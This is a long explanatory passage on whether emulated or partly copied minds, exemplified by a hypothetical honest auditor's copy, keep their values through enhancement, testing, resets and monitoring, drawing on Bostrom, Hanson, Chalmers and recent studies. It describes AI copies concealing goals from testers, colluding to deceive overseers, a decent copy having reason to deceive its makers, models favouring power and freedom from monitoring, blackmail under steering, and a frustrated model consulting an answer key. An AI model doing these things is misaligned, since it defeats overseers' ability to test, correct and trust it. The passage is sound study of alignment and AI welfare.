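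Bostrom notes that humans often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are. For example, some people who don't much like children decide to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake once it arrives. He suggests that this choice can make sense in terms of their existing values, because they may already want to become someone who cares in that way, or want the experience of being a parent. But it shows that a sane, thoughtful person may accept a large change in what she cares about, while a robot that wants only to play chess never would.

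Ruth would surely refuse a pill that made her want to kill. The argument applies to changes in her values that are large, obvious and repugnant, but much less to changes that come from side effects and temptations.

### Many small pills

In the blogger Scott Alexander's version of the offer, Gandhi can have a million dollars if he takes a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. He would still be an extremely peaceful man, and he could save lives with the money, so he accepts, and then he receives the same offer again.

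Suppose that each version of Gandhi would be comfortable becoming at most 5% less reluctant to kill than he currently is. The original Gandhi plans to stop after five pills. But after taking five, he is less reluctant than he was when he made the plan, and he sees no great harm in taking a few more. He continues until he is a murderer, although no version of him agreed to a change that he considered serious.

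Alexander proposes fixing a limit before taking the first pill. Gandhi could swear to take only five. If he didn't trust his future self, he could give his most precious possessions to a friend and tell the friend to destroy them if he took a sixth. The exact limit is somewhat arbitrary, but it works if later versions of Gandhi can't move it.

Ruth might receive an offer like this as a series of upgrades. Each improves her concentration but slightly dulls the unease she feels when she leaves a doubt out of a report. She could decide in advance to accept only five, and let an unmodified copy of herself control the upgrades.

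Her limit would be harder to set than Gandhi's. Nobody can measure honesty to the nearest 1%, so she would have to count upgrades and hope that none did more damage than it appeared to. A much more intelligent Ruth might also persuade the copy to move the limit. If rival projects accepted a hundred upgrades, stopping at five could leave her unable to compete. A fixed limit is still a sensible precaution, but it works best for someone who needs only a modest increase in intelligence.

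### Enhancement by trial and selection

Even if nobody understood how the brain produces intelligence, a team could search for these upgrades by trial and selection, as evolution does. It would make many copies of an emulation, change each one's brain slightly at random, test how well the copies think, keep the best and discard the rest. It would then repeat the process with copies of the winners, many times over.

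Hanson doubts that this would achieve much, because brains are complicated and nearly every random change would make them worse. But some people function well after surgeons remove half of their brain, which suggests that brains can tolerate substantial alteration. A team that could make thousands of copies could also keep trying after many failures, if it was willing to treat the copies so badly.

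The danger to values comes from what the test leaves out. A test of reasoning won't detect a loss of compassion, so a copy that has become both cleverer and colder will win. Suppose, for illustration, that each random change typically raises or lowers compassion by a tenth of a standard deviation, where one standard deviation is an ordinary difference between two people. If these effects have nothing to do with intelligence, they partly cancel out. After 100 generations, the typical total change is

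0.1 × √100 = 1 standard deviation

in one direction or the other.

A slight connection between intelligence and coldness would be much worse. Perhaps a copy that worries less about others can concentrate better on the test. Let the correlation between a change's effects on intelligence and on compassion be only −0.1, and let the team keep the best of 100 copies each time. The winner of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations better than the typical copy in that round. The expected fall in compassion over 100 generations is then

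100 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 2.5 = 2.5 standard deviations

An emulation that started with average compassion would end up with less compassion than about 99% of people, even though nobody had tried to make it cruel.

Long gaps between generations could reduce this drift by giving the improved emulations more time to think before each new risk. During each gap, they would study the procedure that had produced them and look for ways to select for compassion as well as intelligence. Eventually they might understand their own brains well enough to make deliberate improvements with little further damage. The outcome depends on whether they reach that point before their values have changed too much. The team could also stop early, once the emulations were somewhat more intelligent than any human, and ask them to work on aligning other kinds of AI.

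Either kind of restraint would be difficult if several groups had the technology, since the group that hurried would get ahead. A company or government with a monopoly could wait without falling behind, and so could many groups under strict regulation. Testing would also impose some delay, because the best way to find out whether a mind can do difficult research is to give it some, which might take months of subjective time. Other emulations could monitor the test during those months.

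Making random changes to copies of a person would create large numbers of confused or suffering copies, because most such changes do harm. Someone with Ruth's conscience might refuse to let anyone do this to copies of herself. The people who agreed would tend to be those who were not horrified by the prospect, and they would be a worrying starting point for a superintelligence.

### The odds over many changes

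Deliberate upgrades would be safer than random ones, but even very reliable upgrades become risky in large numbers. Suppose that each change preserves what matters in an emulation's values with probability 0.99, and that the failures are independent. The probability that all of 100 changes preserve it is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If each change is safe with probability 0.999, the figure rises to about 0.90.

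| Probability that one change is safe | All of 10 changes safe | All of 100 changes safe | All of 1,000 changes safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

To keep the total risk the same, making ten times as many changes requires each change to be about ten times safer. Nobody knows how many changes it would take to get from a human to a superintelligence, so the level of safety each one needs is also unknown.

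The calculation is too pessimistic in treating every failure as permanent. If an upgrade made Ruth a little less honest but left her caring about honesty, she might notice the change and want to reverse it. But she would lack that motive if the upgrade damaged her concern for honesty.

An unmodified copy of Ruth could inspect each change. If she catches nine failures in ten and the team undoes them, uncorrected failures fall from one in 100 changes to about one in 1,000. The probability that 100 changes all go well then rises from 0.37 to about 0.90. Only emulation makes it possible to keep the original person available to do these inspections.

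Her accuracy would probably fall as her successor became more intelligent. At first she could read its reports and see whether it had left out any doubts. Later it might defend its decisions with arguments that would take her years to follow, and a dishonest successor could produce arguments as convincing as an honest one's. If she caught nine failures in ten during the first 50 changes and none after that, the probability would be

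0.999⁵⁰ × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.58

Each version of Ruth could instead inspect the next one. The two would be close enough in intelligence to understand each other, but this repeats Gandhi's mistake, since a version that has already drifted would judge the next step by its own altered standards. It would be better to combine the two methods, with the original deciding which questions to ask and slightly improved copies helping her understand the answers. Even then, if the original Ruth is too easily impressed by politeness, she could miss the same fault in every successor, and the assumption of independent failures would be wrong.

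### Successors and their loyalties

Chalmers considers this problem over generations of AI, each of which designs a more intelligent one. If we create systems that value scientific progress, they have reason to create successors that value it too. But he sees several ways this could fail. In a crisis, an AI might have to build a powerful successor at once to save the world, with no time to get its values right. Even if every generation tries to pass on its values, creating or enhancing a mind may have unforeseen effects.

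He suggests giving the first systems a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people can study each generation before allowing the next, though he thinks this precaution is far from foolproof. With an emulation, engineers could choose a source person who already had the aversion instead of working out how to install it. Ruth, for example, might prefer to wait for a second opinion before creating a successor.

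Hanson rejects the goal of making later generations keep our values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he argues that it would be easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones to preserve specific loyalties, under contracts that courts enforce. He believes history offers many successful examples. Retired people, for instance, can live on their pensions even though they have little control over young workers' values.

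Chalmers replies that systems much more powerful than humans might want nothing that humans could offer, and might have little reason to respect human law. Whether they kept their contracts would depend on their values, so the original problem would remain. He points to what happened when indigenous peoples dealt with invaders. Chalmers has the stronger argument about superintelligence, but Hanson's approach suits emulations of roughly human ability, who would need other people's cooperation and could lose a lot by breaking the law.

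### Moral growth

The word "drift" covers changes in values that an agent would not have endorsed beforehand, and some of those changes are improvements. John Newton captained slave ships as a young man and later campaigned against the slave trade. As a captain, he might well have refused a pill that would make him an abolitionist. If an emulation of someone from his time had protected its values as firmly as Gandhi does in the murder-pill thought experiment, it might still defend slavery today.

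Philosophers have long disagreed about whether greater intelligence tends to produce this kind of improvement. Chalmers contrasts David Hume, who thought that a perfectly rational being could have any values at all, with Immanuel Kant, who thought that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right and intelligence brings rationality, rapid growth in intelligence might lead to what Chalmers calls a "morality explosion". A superintelligent Ruth would then abandon some of the original's values because they were mistaken, and we should welcome the change. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view but isn't certain.

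Bostrom holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. He argues that this could be true even if some moral facts motivate everyone who fully grasps them, because a very intelligent agent might lack the ability to grasp them. An article from Oxford University Press (2015) supports Hume's side by pointing to the variety of possible AI systems. Superintelligence might develop from programs for making paperclips, winning wars or trading shares, and it seems absurd to expect all the resulting systems to end up with the same goals.

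These arguments are strong for AI in general but weaker for emulations, because an emulated person starts with human concerns and whatever ability humans have to appreciate moral reasons. If any kind of AI would become more moral by becoming more intelligent, an emulation of a decent person is a good candidate. But plenty of brilliant people have behaved terribly, so nobody should rely on greater intelligence to make an emulation more moral.

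Hume treats desires as separate from reasoning, but Chalmers says it isn't obvious that human minds work that way. If Ruth's values and her reasoning depend on the same processes, nobody could make her much more intelligent without changing her values. A project would then have to expect some change and try to judge whether it was for the better.

One way to judge whether a change in values is growth or drift is to explain the successor's reasons to the unmodified copy. For example, a more intelligent Ruth might decide that auditors should sometimes deceive a client to protect the public. If the unmodified Ruth agrees with the argument, the change looks like growth by her own standards. If she disagrees, the successor may have drifted, or the unmodified Ruth may have failed to understand something true. Her agreement isn't conclusive either, because a sufficiently clever successor could persuade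 her of almost anything. The test is most useful when the two are close in intelligence.

It would also help to know what caused the change. Suppose the successor changed her mind after studying frauds that honest auditors had failed to stop. People ordinarily learn this way, and the original can check those cases herself. If the change appeared the day after an upgrade that weakened her feelings of guilt, there is good reason to undo it. Some cases would be harder to classify. An upgrade to Ruth's imagination might make distant people's suffering so vivid to her that she gives away most of what she owns. An engineer caused that change, but Ruth could reasonably say that she now sees something she used to ignore.

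### Emulations compared with designed AI

Bostrom treats an AI's design and its human origins as separate grounds for predicting what it will want. If competent designers built an AI to pursue a goal stably, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. If the AI began as a copy of a person, we can expect it to keep some of that person's motives, but Bostrom warns that the copying, the emulation's later experience or its enhancement could easily corrupt them. He doesn't say which kind of AI would be easier to predict, but his warning raises the possibility that an emulation would develop less predictably than a well-designed AI.

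An emulated person's values are probably harder to preserve through self-modification than a designed AI's goal. A designer could store an AI's goal separately from the parts that need improvement and check after every upgrade that it had not changed. Nobody designed the human brain with this separation. A person's honesty, for example, may depend on memories, emotions and habits throughout the brain, and almost any upgrade could affect one of them.

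The best reply is that emulation should be compared with AI that people can build, and nobody knows how to build the well-designed AI in this comparison. Companies that train language models can't store a goal in one place or read it off afterwards, and Lindsey reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly to new situations. Psychologists can say roughly how much a middle-aged person's values will change in 12 years, and in which direction. Nobody has comparable evidence for a language model, because none has been in use for that long.

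The reply succeeds for an emulation that works for a decade or two without upgrades. It is much less convincing for one that becomes superintelligent, because we can infer little from human lives about a mind that has been altered a hundred times. Advocates of emulation can still argue that damaged human values would be better than alien ones. If an upgrade only changed how much weight Ruth gave to honesty and kindness, the world she created might still be good for people to live in. But an upgrade could also destroy her compassion and leave her wish for company and for control over others. She might then want to keep people alive and dominate them, whereas an AI that cared only about paperclips might kill everyone but would have no such desire.

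## Testing, adjusting and resetting the copy

If Ruth's copy turned out a little less honest than Ruth, its makers could adjust its brain, or switch it off and restart it from an earlier saved state, which no employer can do with a human auditor. If such repairs worked, the scan and the choice of person would not have to be perfect. But some repairs would weaken the reason for trusting an emulation, and if the copy can suffer, some would also be serious wrongs.

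### Changing an emulation's motives

Bostrom uses the term "emulation modulation" for adjusting the motives an emulation has inherited, either with the digital equivalent of drugs or by other changes to its brain. For example, some antidepressants slow how quickly neurons reabsorb serotonin, and a programmer could get a similar effect by lowering the reabsorption rate in the model. This only works if the model includes serotonin. Level 4 models, which some experts think would be detailed enough to emulate a brain, leave it out.

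Such treatments would be easier to study in an emulation than in a patient. A team could start two runs from the same saved state, change the serotonin setting in one, and put both through the same day, whereas a psychiatrist cannot give one person both a drug and a placebo on the same morning. Zanichelli and colleagues note that clinicians hope to use emulations in this way to save some of the time and cost of trials on living patients. The team could also treat only one region of the brain.

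Today's drugs are imprecise. MDMA may temporarily make people more empathetic and oxytocin may make them more trusting, but Bostrom concedes that the effects vary a lot with the circumstances. He expects better drugs in future but leaves open whether modulation could ever be precise enough to keep an emulation safe as it became superintelligent.

The online reading group on Bostrom's book raised a good objection. People who worry about an AI's values often have subtle errors in mind, such as a machine that promotes a version of happiness slightly different from the one people would want on reflection. It is hard to imagine a drug that corrects an error like that. Engineers who had one would need to know which version of happiness was right and how to make a mind want it, so they would understand values well enough to specify them and would hardly need to copy Ruth's.

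One reply is that rough correction takes much less knowledge. A doctor can lower the dose for a Parkinson's patient who has started gambling without a theory of what is worth wanting, because the patient's family can describe what he was like before. Similarly, a team could adjust a listless copy of Ruth until it was as energetic as she used to be. This reply holds for large faults that show up when the copy is compared with Ruth's past. It doesn't help with subtle faults or with situations Ruth never faced, so it supports using emulations as trusted workers more than turning one into a superintelligence.

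Even a rough correction could do unexpected damage. Brains cope fairly well with ageing and minor injuries, which animals have always had to survive, but there was no selection pressure for them to withstand someone suddenly changing one chemical setting throughout the brain.

Adjusting the copy also weakens the argument for trusting it, which is that it contains the mechanism that made Ruth honest. If the team tries fifty settings and keeps one that passes its honesty tests, people have to trust the tests instead. A company that trains a language model has much the same problem, because some changes make a system honest and others only make it better at seeming honest. An adjustment weakens the argument only a little when it brings the copy closer to Ruth, for instance by restoring the hormone levels that doctors measured in her blood. Editing the copy simply because the team dislikes what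 it does weakens the argument a lot.

Moods can be adjusted in other kinds of AI too. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers strengthened the pattern of activity associated with desperation in a language model. The model's rate of blackmail in one test rose from 22% to 72%, although its goals and situation had not changed. Training by Jhaveri and colleagues also made the model Gemma 3 27B less frustrated when someone kept rejecting its answers. An emulation's main advantage here is that its makers can compare it with a real person.

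### Emulations that oversee one another

Bostrom also suggests institution design, which means putting emulations into an organisation whose rules keep it safe even if some members go wrong. When a new enhancement becomes available, a few members receive it first, and members without it study the effects before anyone else receives it. Members corrupted by the enhancement lose their say in important decisions. This arrangement is a more formal version of having an unmodified Ruth inspect her successors.

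The organisation can work only as well as its tests do. Its members can check a test on minds like their own, but they have to use it on minds more intelligent than any they have known.

Even if the members were all copies of one person, they would not necessarily share all their aims. Bostrom points out that a copy of a selfish man cares about itself, not about the man or his other copies. Selfish copies might therefore report one another for a reward. Copies of someone devoted to a cause would all want the same thing, so they could more easily agree to deceive their overseers. Bostrom thinks the approach deserves more work, but isn't sure it would be more reliable with emulations than with other kinds of AI.

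### Restarting from a saved copy

Salamon describes a simpler correction, in which you save a copy of yourself at a moment of peak productivity and "reboot from disk" if you feel differently after a while. She adds that Big Brother could do the same to keep your goals the way he wants them.

Suppose the team saves Ruth's copy when it is rested and in good spirits, and returns it to that state after every 30 working days. The copy never grows tired of the job, and its values have little time to drift. The team can also undo a bad upgrade completely. In principle, a project could get centuries of work from a mind that is never more than a few weeks older than when it was saved.

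But the copy forgets everything it learned in those weeks. It could leave notes for the next run, though the notes would pile up. If each run leaves a report that takes an hour to read, then after 240 runs the reading takes

240 hours ÷ 8 hours a day = 30 days

which is the whole of the next run. The copies would have to write summaries, and a summary can't replace years of practice at spotting fraud. Notes can also carry drift from one run to the next. If one run convinces itself that small lies to clients are harmless, it may write down its reasons, and the next run will probably trust them because it recognises its own way of thinking.

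Restarting the copy also restores any flaws in the saved state. If someone finds an argument that persuades the copy to sign false accounts, the same argument will work after every restart, because the copy can't remember being fooled.

Resetting the copy to an earlier state erases moral growth as well as drift. If John Newton had been an emulation and his owners had kept resetting him to his state as a slave-ship captain, he would never have become an abolitionist. The team could instead save the copy's later state as the new starting point whenever the copy seemed to have improved. The copy's values would then depend partly on the team's judgement, and a team that disliked criticism might find a reason to reset any copy that began to criticise it.

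### Screening a mind that can pretend

Eth expected existing psychiatric knowledge to help people spot a dangerous emulation, and Salamon calls emulations "a relatively known quantity" compared with other AI. This view has some merit, because a psychiatrist would recognise a warning sign if Ruth's copy lost all interest in her sister, whereas nobody knows what the equivalent would be in a completely new kind of mind.

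Saved copies would also let a psychologist interview the same copy twenty times, approaching a sensitive subject differently each time, without the copy remembering any of the earlier interviews. This is impossible with a patient. A copy that lied would be likely to contradict itself because it couldn't remember its earlier answers, while an honest copy would have less trouble staying consistent because it could just tell the truth each time.

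People can hide their motives, and a faithful copy would inherit that ability. Bostrom notes that emulations of human intelligence could plan ahead and conceal certain goals while anyone was watching. Humans often reveal their motives through expressions and gestures they don't control, but an emulation that speaks through a simulated face might reveal much less.

An intelligent emulation would also know that its makers test it. If they staged 999 fake opportunities to steal for every real one, a dishonest copy that couldn't tell them apart should assume that any opportunity was 99.9% likely to be a trap. This would give it a strong reason to behave well, which is useful in itself. But its good behaviour would reveal little about what it would do if it were sure that an opportunity was real. Language models present the same difficulty, since they can sometimes recognise a test.

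Tests can also miss how the copy behaves in different moods. Jhaveri and colleagues point out that people usually evaluate a fresh copy of a language model, and so test it in only one emotional state. They propose giving the model a history of successes and failures before testing it. The makers of Ruth's copy would face the same problem if they always restarted it from a moment when she was in a good mood. To learn how it behaves when it is humiliated or grieving, they might have to humiliate it or make it believe that Ruth's husband has died.

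### Sandberg's principle and the case of Emma

Whether such a test would wrong anyone depends on whether the copy has experiences that matter morally. Because nobody knows how to settle this, Sandberg told Gizmodo that people should perhaps treat an emulation as if its mind might work just like the original's. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a similar principle of analogy for judging how to treat virtual animals. Applied to humans, the principle implies that an emulation's suffering is as bad as a human's, as Sandberg said in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*.

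Engineers can apply the principle by asking whether they would do the same thing to Ruth, but they shouldn't apply it mechanically. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that current human norms may not always suit digital minds. Stopping all activity in Ruth's brain for a year would kill her, whereas pausing her copy for a year might be no worse for it than a night's sleep.

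The philosophers Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) that aligning an AI could easily wrong it, if the AI deserves moral consideration. Their example is an imaginary emulation called Emma, which a company builds in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She starts as a sort of average of their brains and needs millions of subjective years of trial and error before she can think coherently.

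The company then tests her values by letting her believe that she has escaped and watching what she does. When she makes a bad choice, engineers erase her memory, alter her brain and test her again. They put her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her values survive. They also keep returning her to earlier states, because they have found that she does office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday. She spends about ten million subjective years having her goals refined before the first customers can use her.

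Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this story. The table lists the five that apply most directly to testing and adjusting a copy of one person.

| What the company does | The wrong | Possible remedy | Why the remedy falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes failed copies | Destroying a person | Save backups | The company creates still more persons and may eventually delete them too |
| Uses painful training and tests | Causing suffering | Block brain states known to involve pain | Emma spends long periods in states that no human brain has been in |
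| Stages fake escapes | Deception | None that keeps the test useful | The test works only if she believes it |
| Edits her beliefs and goals | Brainwashing | Give her values that welcome the treatment | Engineers can instil those values only by manipulating her |
| Keeps her in a secure system | Confining an innocent person | Give her freedom inside it | A comfortable prison is still a prison |

In the other five, the company creates Emma for its own purposes, watches her constantly, makes her work without fair pay, limits her abilities and denies her any political voice. Bradley and Saad add that her mind might be open to harms that humans can't imagine.

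Bradley and Saad reject the company's possible defence that Emma's life contains enough pleasure to outweigh the harm. They use an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says that supporting a colleague's pay rise would not entitle him to punch her in the nose. In the same way, a happy Emma today could not make up for what the company did to the Emmas it deleted. The company might also claim that a less ethical rival would otherwise succeed first, but if every company reasons like this, they create the race they are worried about.

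The argument doesn't require certainty that Emma is conscious. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable to assign a probability below 1% to her interests mattering as much as a human's. Even at 1%, mistreating her for ten million years does as much expected harm as mistreating a human for 100,000 years.

Emma's story exaggerates the problem for a project that copies one person. She needs millions of years of shaping because she starts as a muddle, whereas a good copy of Ruth would wake up coherent and already honest. The moral problem with alignment is therefore worse when the copy is worse, because a bad copy needs more correction. Early copies probably would be bad. Sandberg told Live Science that flawed scans might produce brain-damaged emulations whom we would have a duty to look after, and that it might be wrong to switch them off. A project might end up caring for dozens of damaged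 copies of Ruth before it produced a healthy one.

It would be reckless to excuse repeated suffering on the grounds that rerunning a painful test from the same saved state adds no further harm. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) asks whether running the same good life many times is worth more than running it once. He takes seriously the view that identical repeats add nothing, and argues that nearly identical ones would then add very little. But he presents the view as an intuition, and his example involves lives that unfold in almost exactly the same way, whereas testers would vary their scenarios to learn something new.

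Bostrom also worries that moral rules that protect emulations could slow research on adjusting their motives, so that some emulations become superintelligent before anyone has learned to correct them. The rules could also let less scrupulous teams take the lead. On the other hand, people would be likely to notice that an emulated human might suffer, but they might not notice this in a less humanlike AI.

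Bradley and Saad want the world to consider halting work on more advanced emulations and deep learning systems until there is a plan for both safety and ethical treatment. They admit this may be unrealistic. Their other suggestions include legal protections and a tax based on how many signs of moral status a system shows and how badly its owner would be treating it if it had that status.

### Consent

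A team that copied Ruth could ask her permission first, which nobody could do with Emma. Ruth could read the test plan and accept that the team would sometimes deceive her copy, much as volunteers for psychology experiments sometimes agree to be misled. The copy would wake up remembering that it had agreed. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible revival, quotes a respondent who makes the related point that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would still express enthusiasm.

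Ruth's consent would not bind her copy. If the copy is a different person, Ruth had no more right to consent for it than for her sister. If the copy is Ruth, it can change its mind, as a volunteer in a medical trial can. The copy needs a right to withdraw in either case, so the team does not have to decide whether it is the same person.

Bostrom suggests relying on volunteers who can stop at any time. The project would store those who stopped and commit to restarting them later, in much better conditions. The right to stop would not endanger anyone, because a paused emulation can't do any harm. Letting an emulation leave the project's computers and live as it liked would be much riskier.

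Resetting the copy could make its right to stop worthless. If the copy refuses to continue on Thursday, the team can restart it from Monday, and it will agree again. The team could do this every week and truthfully report that the emulation now running had consented. Engineers could also get around this right by using emulation modulation to make the copy terrified of being switched off. Bostrom says that an honest guarantee would rule this out. Bradley and Saad add that consent should be informed, which is hard to reconcile with constant deception, and that a person who agrees at one stage may not agree after engineers have altered the person's mind.

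A real right to withdraw would therefore need a record of refusals that no restart could erase, and someone outside the project to enforce the right. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* raises the worry that an emulation may run on a system controlled by someone who doesn't have its interests at heart. *Sims and Vulnerability* argues that emulations' vulnerability depends more on institutional design than on individual ethics. That seems right here, because a kind engineer may leave, and a new owner may not feel bound by her promises.

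### Whether a decent person would resist

Ruth's copy might discover that it had lived through hundreds of fake emergencies and that the team had deleted forty earlier copies. A selfish person's copy might accept compensation and drop the matter, but Ruth's might refuse because it would care about what happened to the next forty copies. The concern for others that made Ruth a good choice would then give her copy a reason to deceive the team.

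Some evidence from language models suggests that an AI can have good character without submitting to control. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained several models on different written principles. One set described a virtuous agent in Aristotle's sense, and another an agent whose purpose is to serve human authorities. The more a model was trained to be virtuous, the more it favoured goals such as gaining power and being free from monitoring. It was also especially good at refusing to help with crimes and other harmful acts. The models trained to serve showed the least interest in power and independence, but they were the easiest for users to turn to harmful ends.

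This is weak evidence about people, because the virtuous agent's principles stressed autonomy and self-worth, so it isn't surprising that the models came to favour independence. But the dilemma applies to Ruth too. If the team edits her copy to obey every order, the copy can no longer refuse a powerful client to his face, as Ruth did, and whoever controls it can order it to sign false accounts.

Mistreatment could also make the copy behave worse without giving it a considered reason to rebel. When Jhaveri and colleagues repeatedly rejected Gemma's answers, the model showed more frustration and looked at an answer key more often, an increase of 38 percentage points. The results are preliminary and come from one model, but people also cut corners when they feel nothing they do is good enough.

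Ruth might accept a lot of checking if she thought it was fair, because she is an auditor and believes that even honest people should let someone inspect their books. The team could tell her copy what kinds of test to expect, keep the cruel ones to a minimum and pause failed copies instead of deleting them. The team would learn somewhat less, because a copy that expects tests is harder to surprise, but the copy would have less reason to hide things.

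Legal rights might also help. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, includes the view that AI safety and AI welfare tend to conflict, and the suggestion that rights to make contracts, own property and sue could serve both. An emulation that could take its makers to court would have less reason to escape from them. Bradley and Saad doubt that a company would willingly pay an emulation fairly, because cheap labour would be much of the reason for building one.

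## AI that copies only part of a person

A project might avoid some of the wrongs in Emma's story by copying less than a whole person. Engineers could try to reproduce only what makes Ruth trustworthy, such as her decisions, her brain activity while she makes them, or the innate drives behind her conscience. They might not have to cut up her brain, and the AI might be less able to suffer. But a partial copy may leave out the mechanism that produces her values.

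### Eth's J-curve

Eth graphed how safe an AI would be against how similar it is to a human brain. The curve is J-shaped, with safety falling at first as the AI becomes more brain-like, then climbing steeply close to a full copy. He combines two trends to get this shape. A more brain-like AI is messier inside, which makes it harder to align with chosen values, but an AI very close to a human brain already has human values such as compassion. Bostrom had earlier concluded, for much the same reasons, that neuromorphic AI was the most dangerous kind.

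The curve is a sketch of Eth's expectations and contains no data. Its dip depends on the assumption that human values arrive late, when the copy is nearly complete. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Let *s* be an AI's similarity to a brain, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for a full copy. Suppose that messiness reduces safety by *s*, and that human values increase it by 2*s*⁴, which stays small until *s* is large. Then

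safety = 2*s*⁴ − *s*

A design with no resemblance to a brain (*s* = 0) scores 0, and a full copy (*s* = 1) scores 1. At *s* = 0.5, the score is 2 × 0.0625 − 0.5 = −0.375, the lowest point on the curve. A partial copy is safer than a design with no resemblance to a brain only when *s* exceeds about 0.79. If human values instead increased safety by 2*s*, the total would be *s*, and any increase in resemblance would make the AI safer.

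An AI can also resemble a brain in different ways. One team might copy only how the cortex learns, while another might copy only the circuits involved in compassion. The two AIs might resemble a brain to the same degree but would probably not be equally safe. The left end of the curve has also changed since 2017. Eth was comparing brain-like AI with programs that people design from the ground up, which he expected to be tidier. Today's language models are very messy inside even though they weren't copied from a brain, so a team that made a language model more brain-like might lose less safety than he thought.

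### Imitating one person's answers

The easiest part of a person to copy is what they say. Researchers interview someone or give them a long questionnaire, put the answers in a language model's prompt, and tell the model to respond as that person would. They often call the result a digital twin, although it uses no measurements of the person's brain.

The best-known project of this kind built replicas of 1,052 American adults. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, and its revised version of November 2026 uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours about their life story and views on current issues. Participants then answered survey questions on subjects such as politics, religion and family, and played five games for real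 money, including one in which a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. They repeated the survey and games two weeks later to show how consistent they were. According to Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, the replicas matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own when they retook the survey.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in the games, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
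|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, or the average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Basic facts such as age, sex and race | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

A figure like 85% sounds more impressive than it is. Someone who always gave the most common answer would score 59.3 / 79.5, or about 75%, on the same scale without knowing anything about the individual. It is more informative to ask how far a replica gets from the crowd towards the person. For the best replicas in the table, that is

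(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) ≈ 67%

or about two-thirds of the way, which is still a real achievement for two hours of talk and a questionnaire. The replicas didn't even need most of the talk. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

The games are closer to a test of values, because participants could keep money or share it. Here the interviews and surveys made no difference, and the replicas did no better than predicting the average choice for everybody. Participants differed from one another in stable ways that a replica could have copied, since their choices correlated at 0.90 with their own choices two weeks later. But the replicas leaned too far towards whatever earned the most money. Park and colleagues also trained a smaller model on other participants' choices, and it gave nearly everyone the same overly generous answer.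 They suggest that an interview may reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is at stake, which a team would need to know to copy Ruth's honesty.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got worse results when they asked replicas about new topics. They compared replicas of 1,784 Americans, each based on the person's answers to more than 500 questions, with the real people in 19 new studies. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. On average, the replicas' answers correlated with the people's at only 0.20, compared with 0.15 for replicas given just 14 demographic facts. By another measure of accuracy, the two kinds of replica scored almost the same (74.8% and 74.6%), and random answers scored 62.9%.

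The correlation was low partly because Peng and colleagues used a hard test. They took one outcome at a time and checked whether people who scored higher than others had replicas that also scored higher. The first version of the Stanford project instead took one person at a time and compared their answers with their replica's across questions. That test is much easier to pass, because almost everyone thinks theft is worse than jaywalking, and a replica that ranks them the same way will seem to match almost anyone. A team that wants to copy Ruth rather than an average auditor has to use the harder test.

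Newer models may be better at telling people apart. In the revised Stanford study, the best replicas agreed with their own person 73% of the time and with a generic replica 64% of the time, whereas replicas based on demographic facts were closer to the generic replica than to their own person. Still, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested whether models could predict people's personality scores, found that the predictions often stayed near the population average, and that a low average error could hide this. This fault would most damage replicas of unusual people. If the team chose Ruth because she is far more honest than most people, a replica that drifts towards the average would lose that quality.

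The most direct evidence on moral choices comes from *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), in which 132 people each decided 40 cases where two patients needed the same kidney. The researchers showed eight language models 20 of a person's decisions and asked them to predict the other 20. The models were right between 51% and 64% of the time, while guessing would be right about half the time. Seeing the person's earlier decisions helped four models and made the other four worse.

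These were models from 2024 and 2025, and later ones might do better. However, the decisions clearly contained enough information, because a small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples predicted the rest with 82% accuracy. The network learned how a person weighs facts such as a patient's age and drinking, but it has no concept of a kidney and can't process a written question, such as which patient should get the last hospital bed. A model can therefore imitate someone's choices well while having almost nothing in common with the process that produced them.

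### Two models with the same record

Suppose engineers train two models on 200 sets of accounts that Ruth reviewed. She signed 180 and refused the other 20, which were false. Model A learns to refuse whenever the accounts are false, while Model B learns to refuse only when they are false and someone is likely to find out. Inspectors were active throughout Ruth's career, so someone was always likely to find out, and so both models reproduce all 200 of her decisions.

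The records therefore give the engineers no reason to prefer one model to the other. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two explanations after seeing some evidence are the odds beforehand, multiplied by how much better one explanation predicts that evidence than the other. Both models predict these records perfectly, so

odds of A over B after the records = odds before × (1 / 1)

If the engineers thought the two equally likely at the start, they should still think so at the end. Another 20,000 sets of accounts from the same period would not change the odds.

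Now suppose a client goes bankrupt, destroys its files and asks each model to sign one last false statement that nobody will ever be able to check. Model A refuses, and model B signs.

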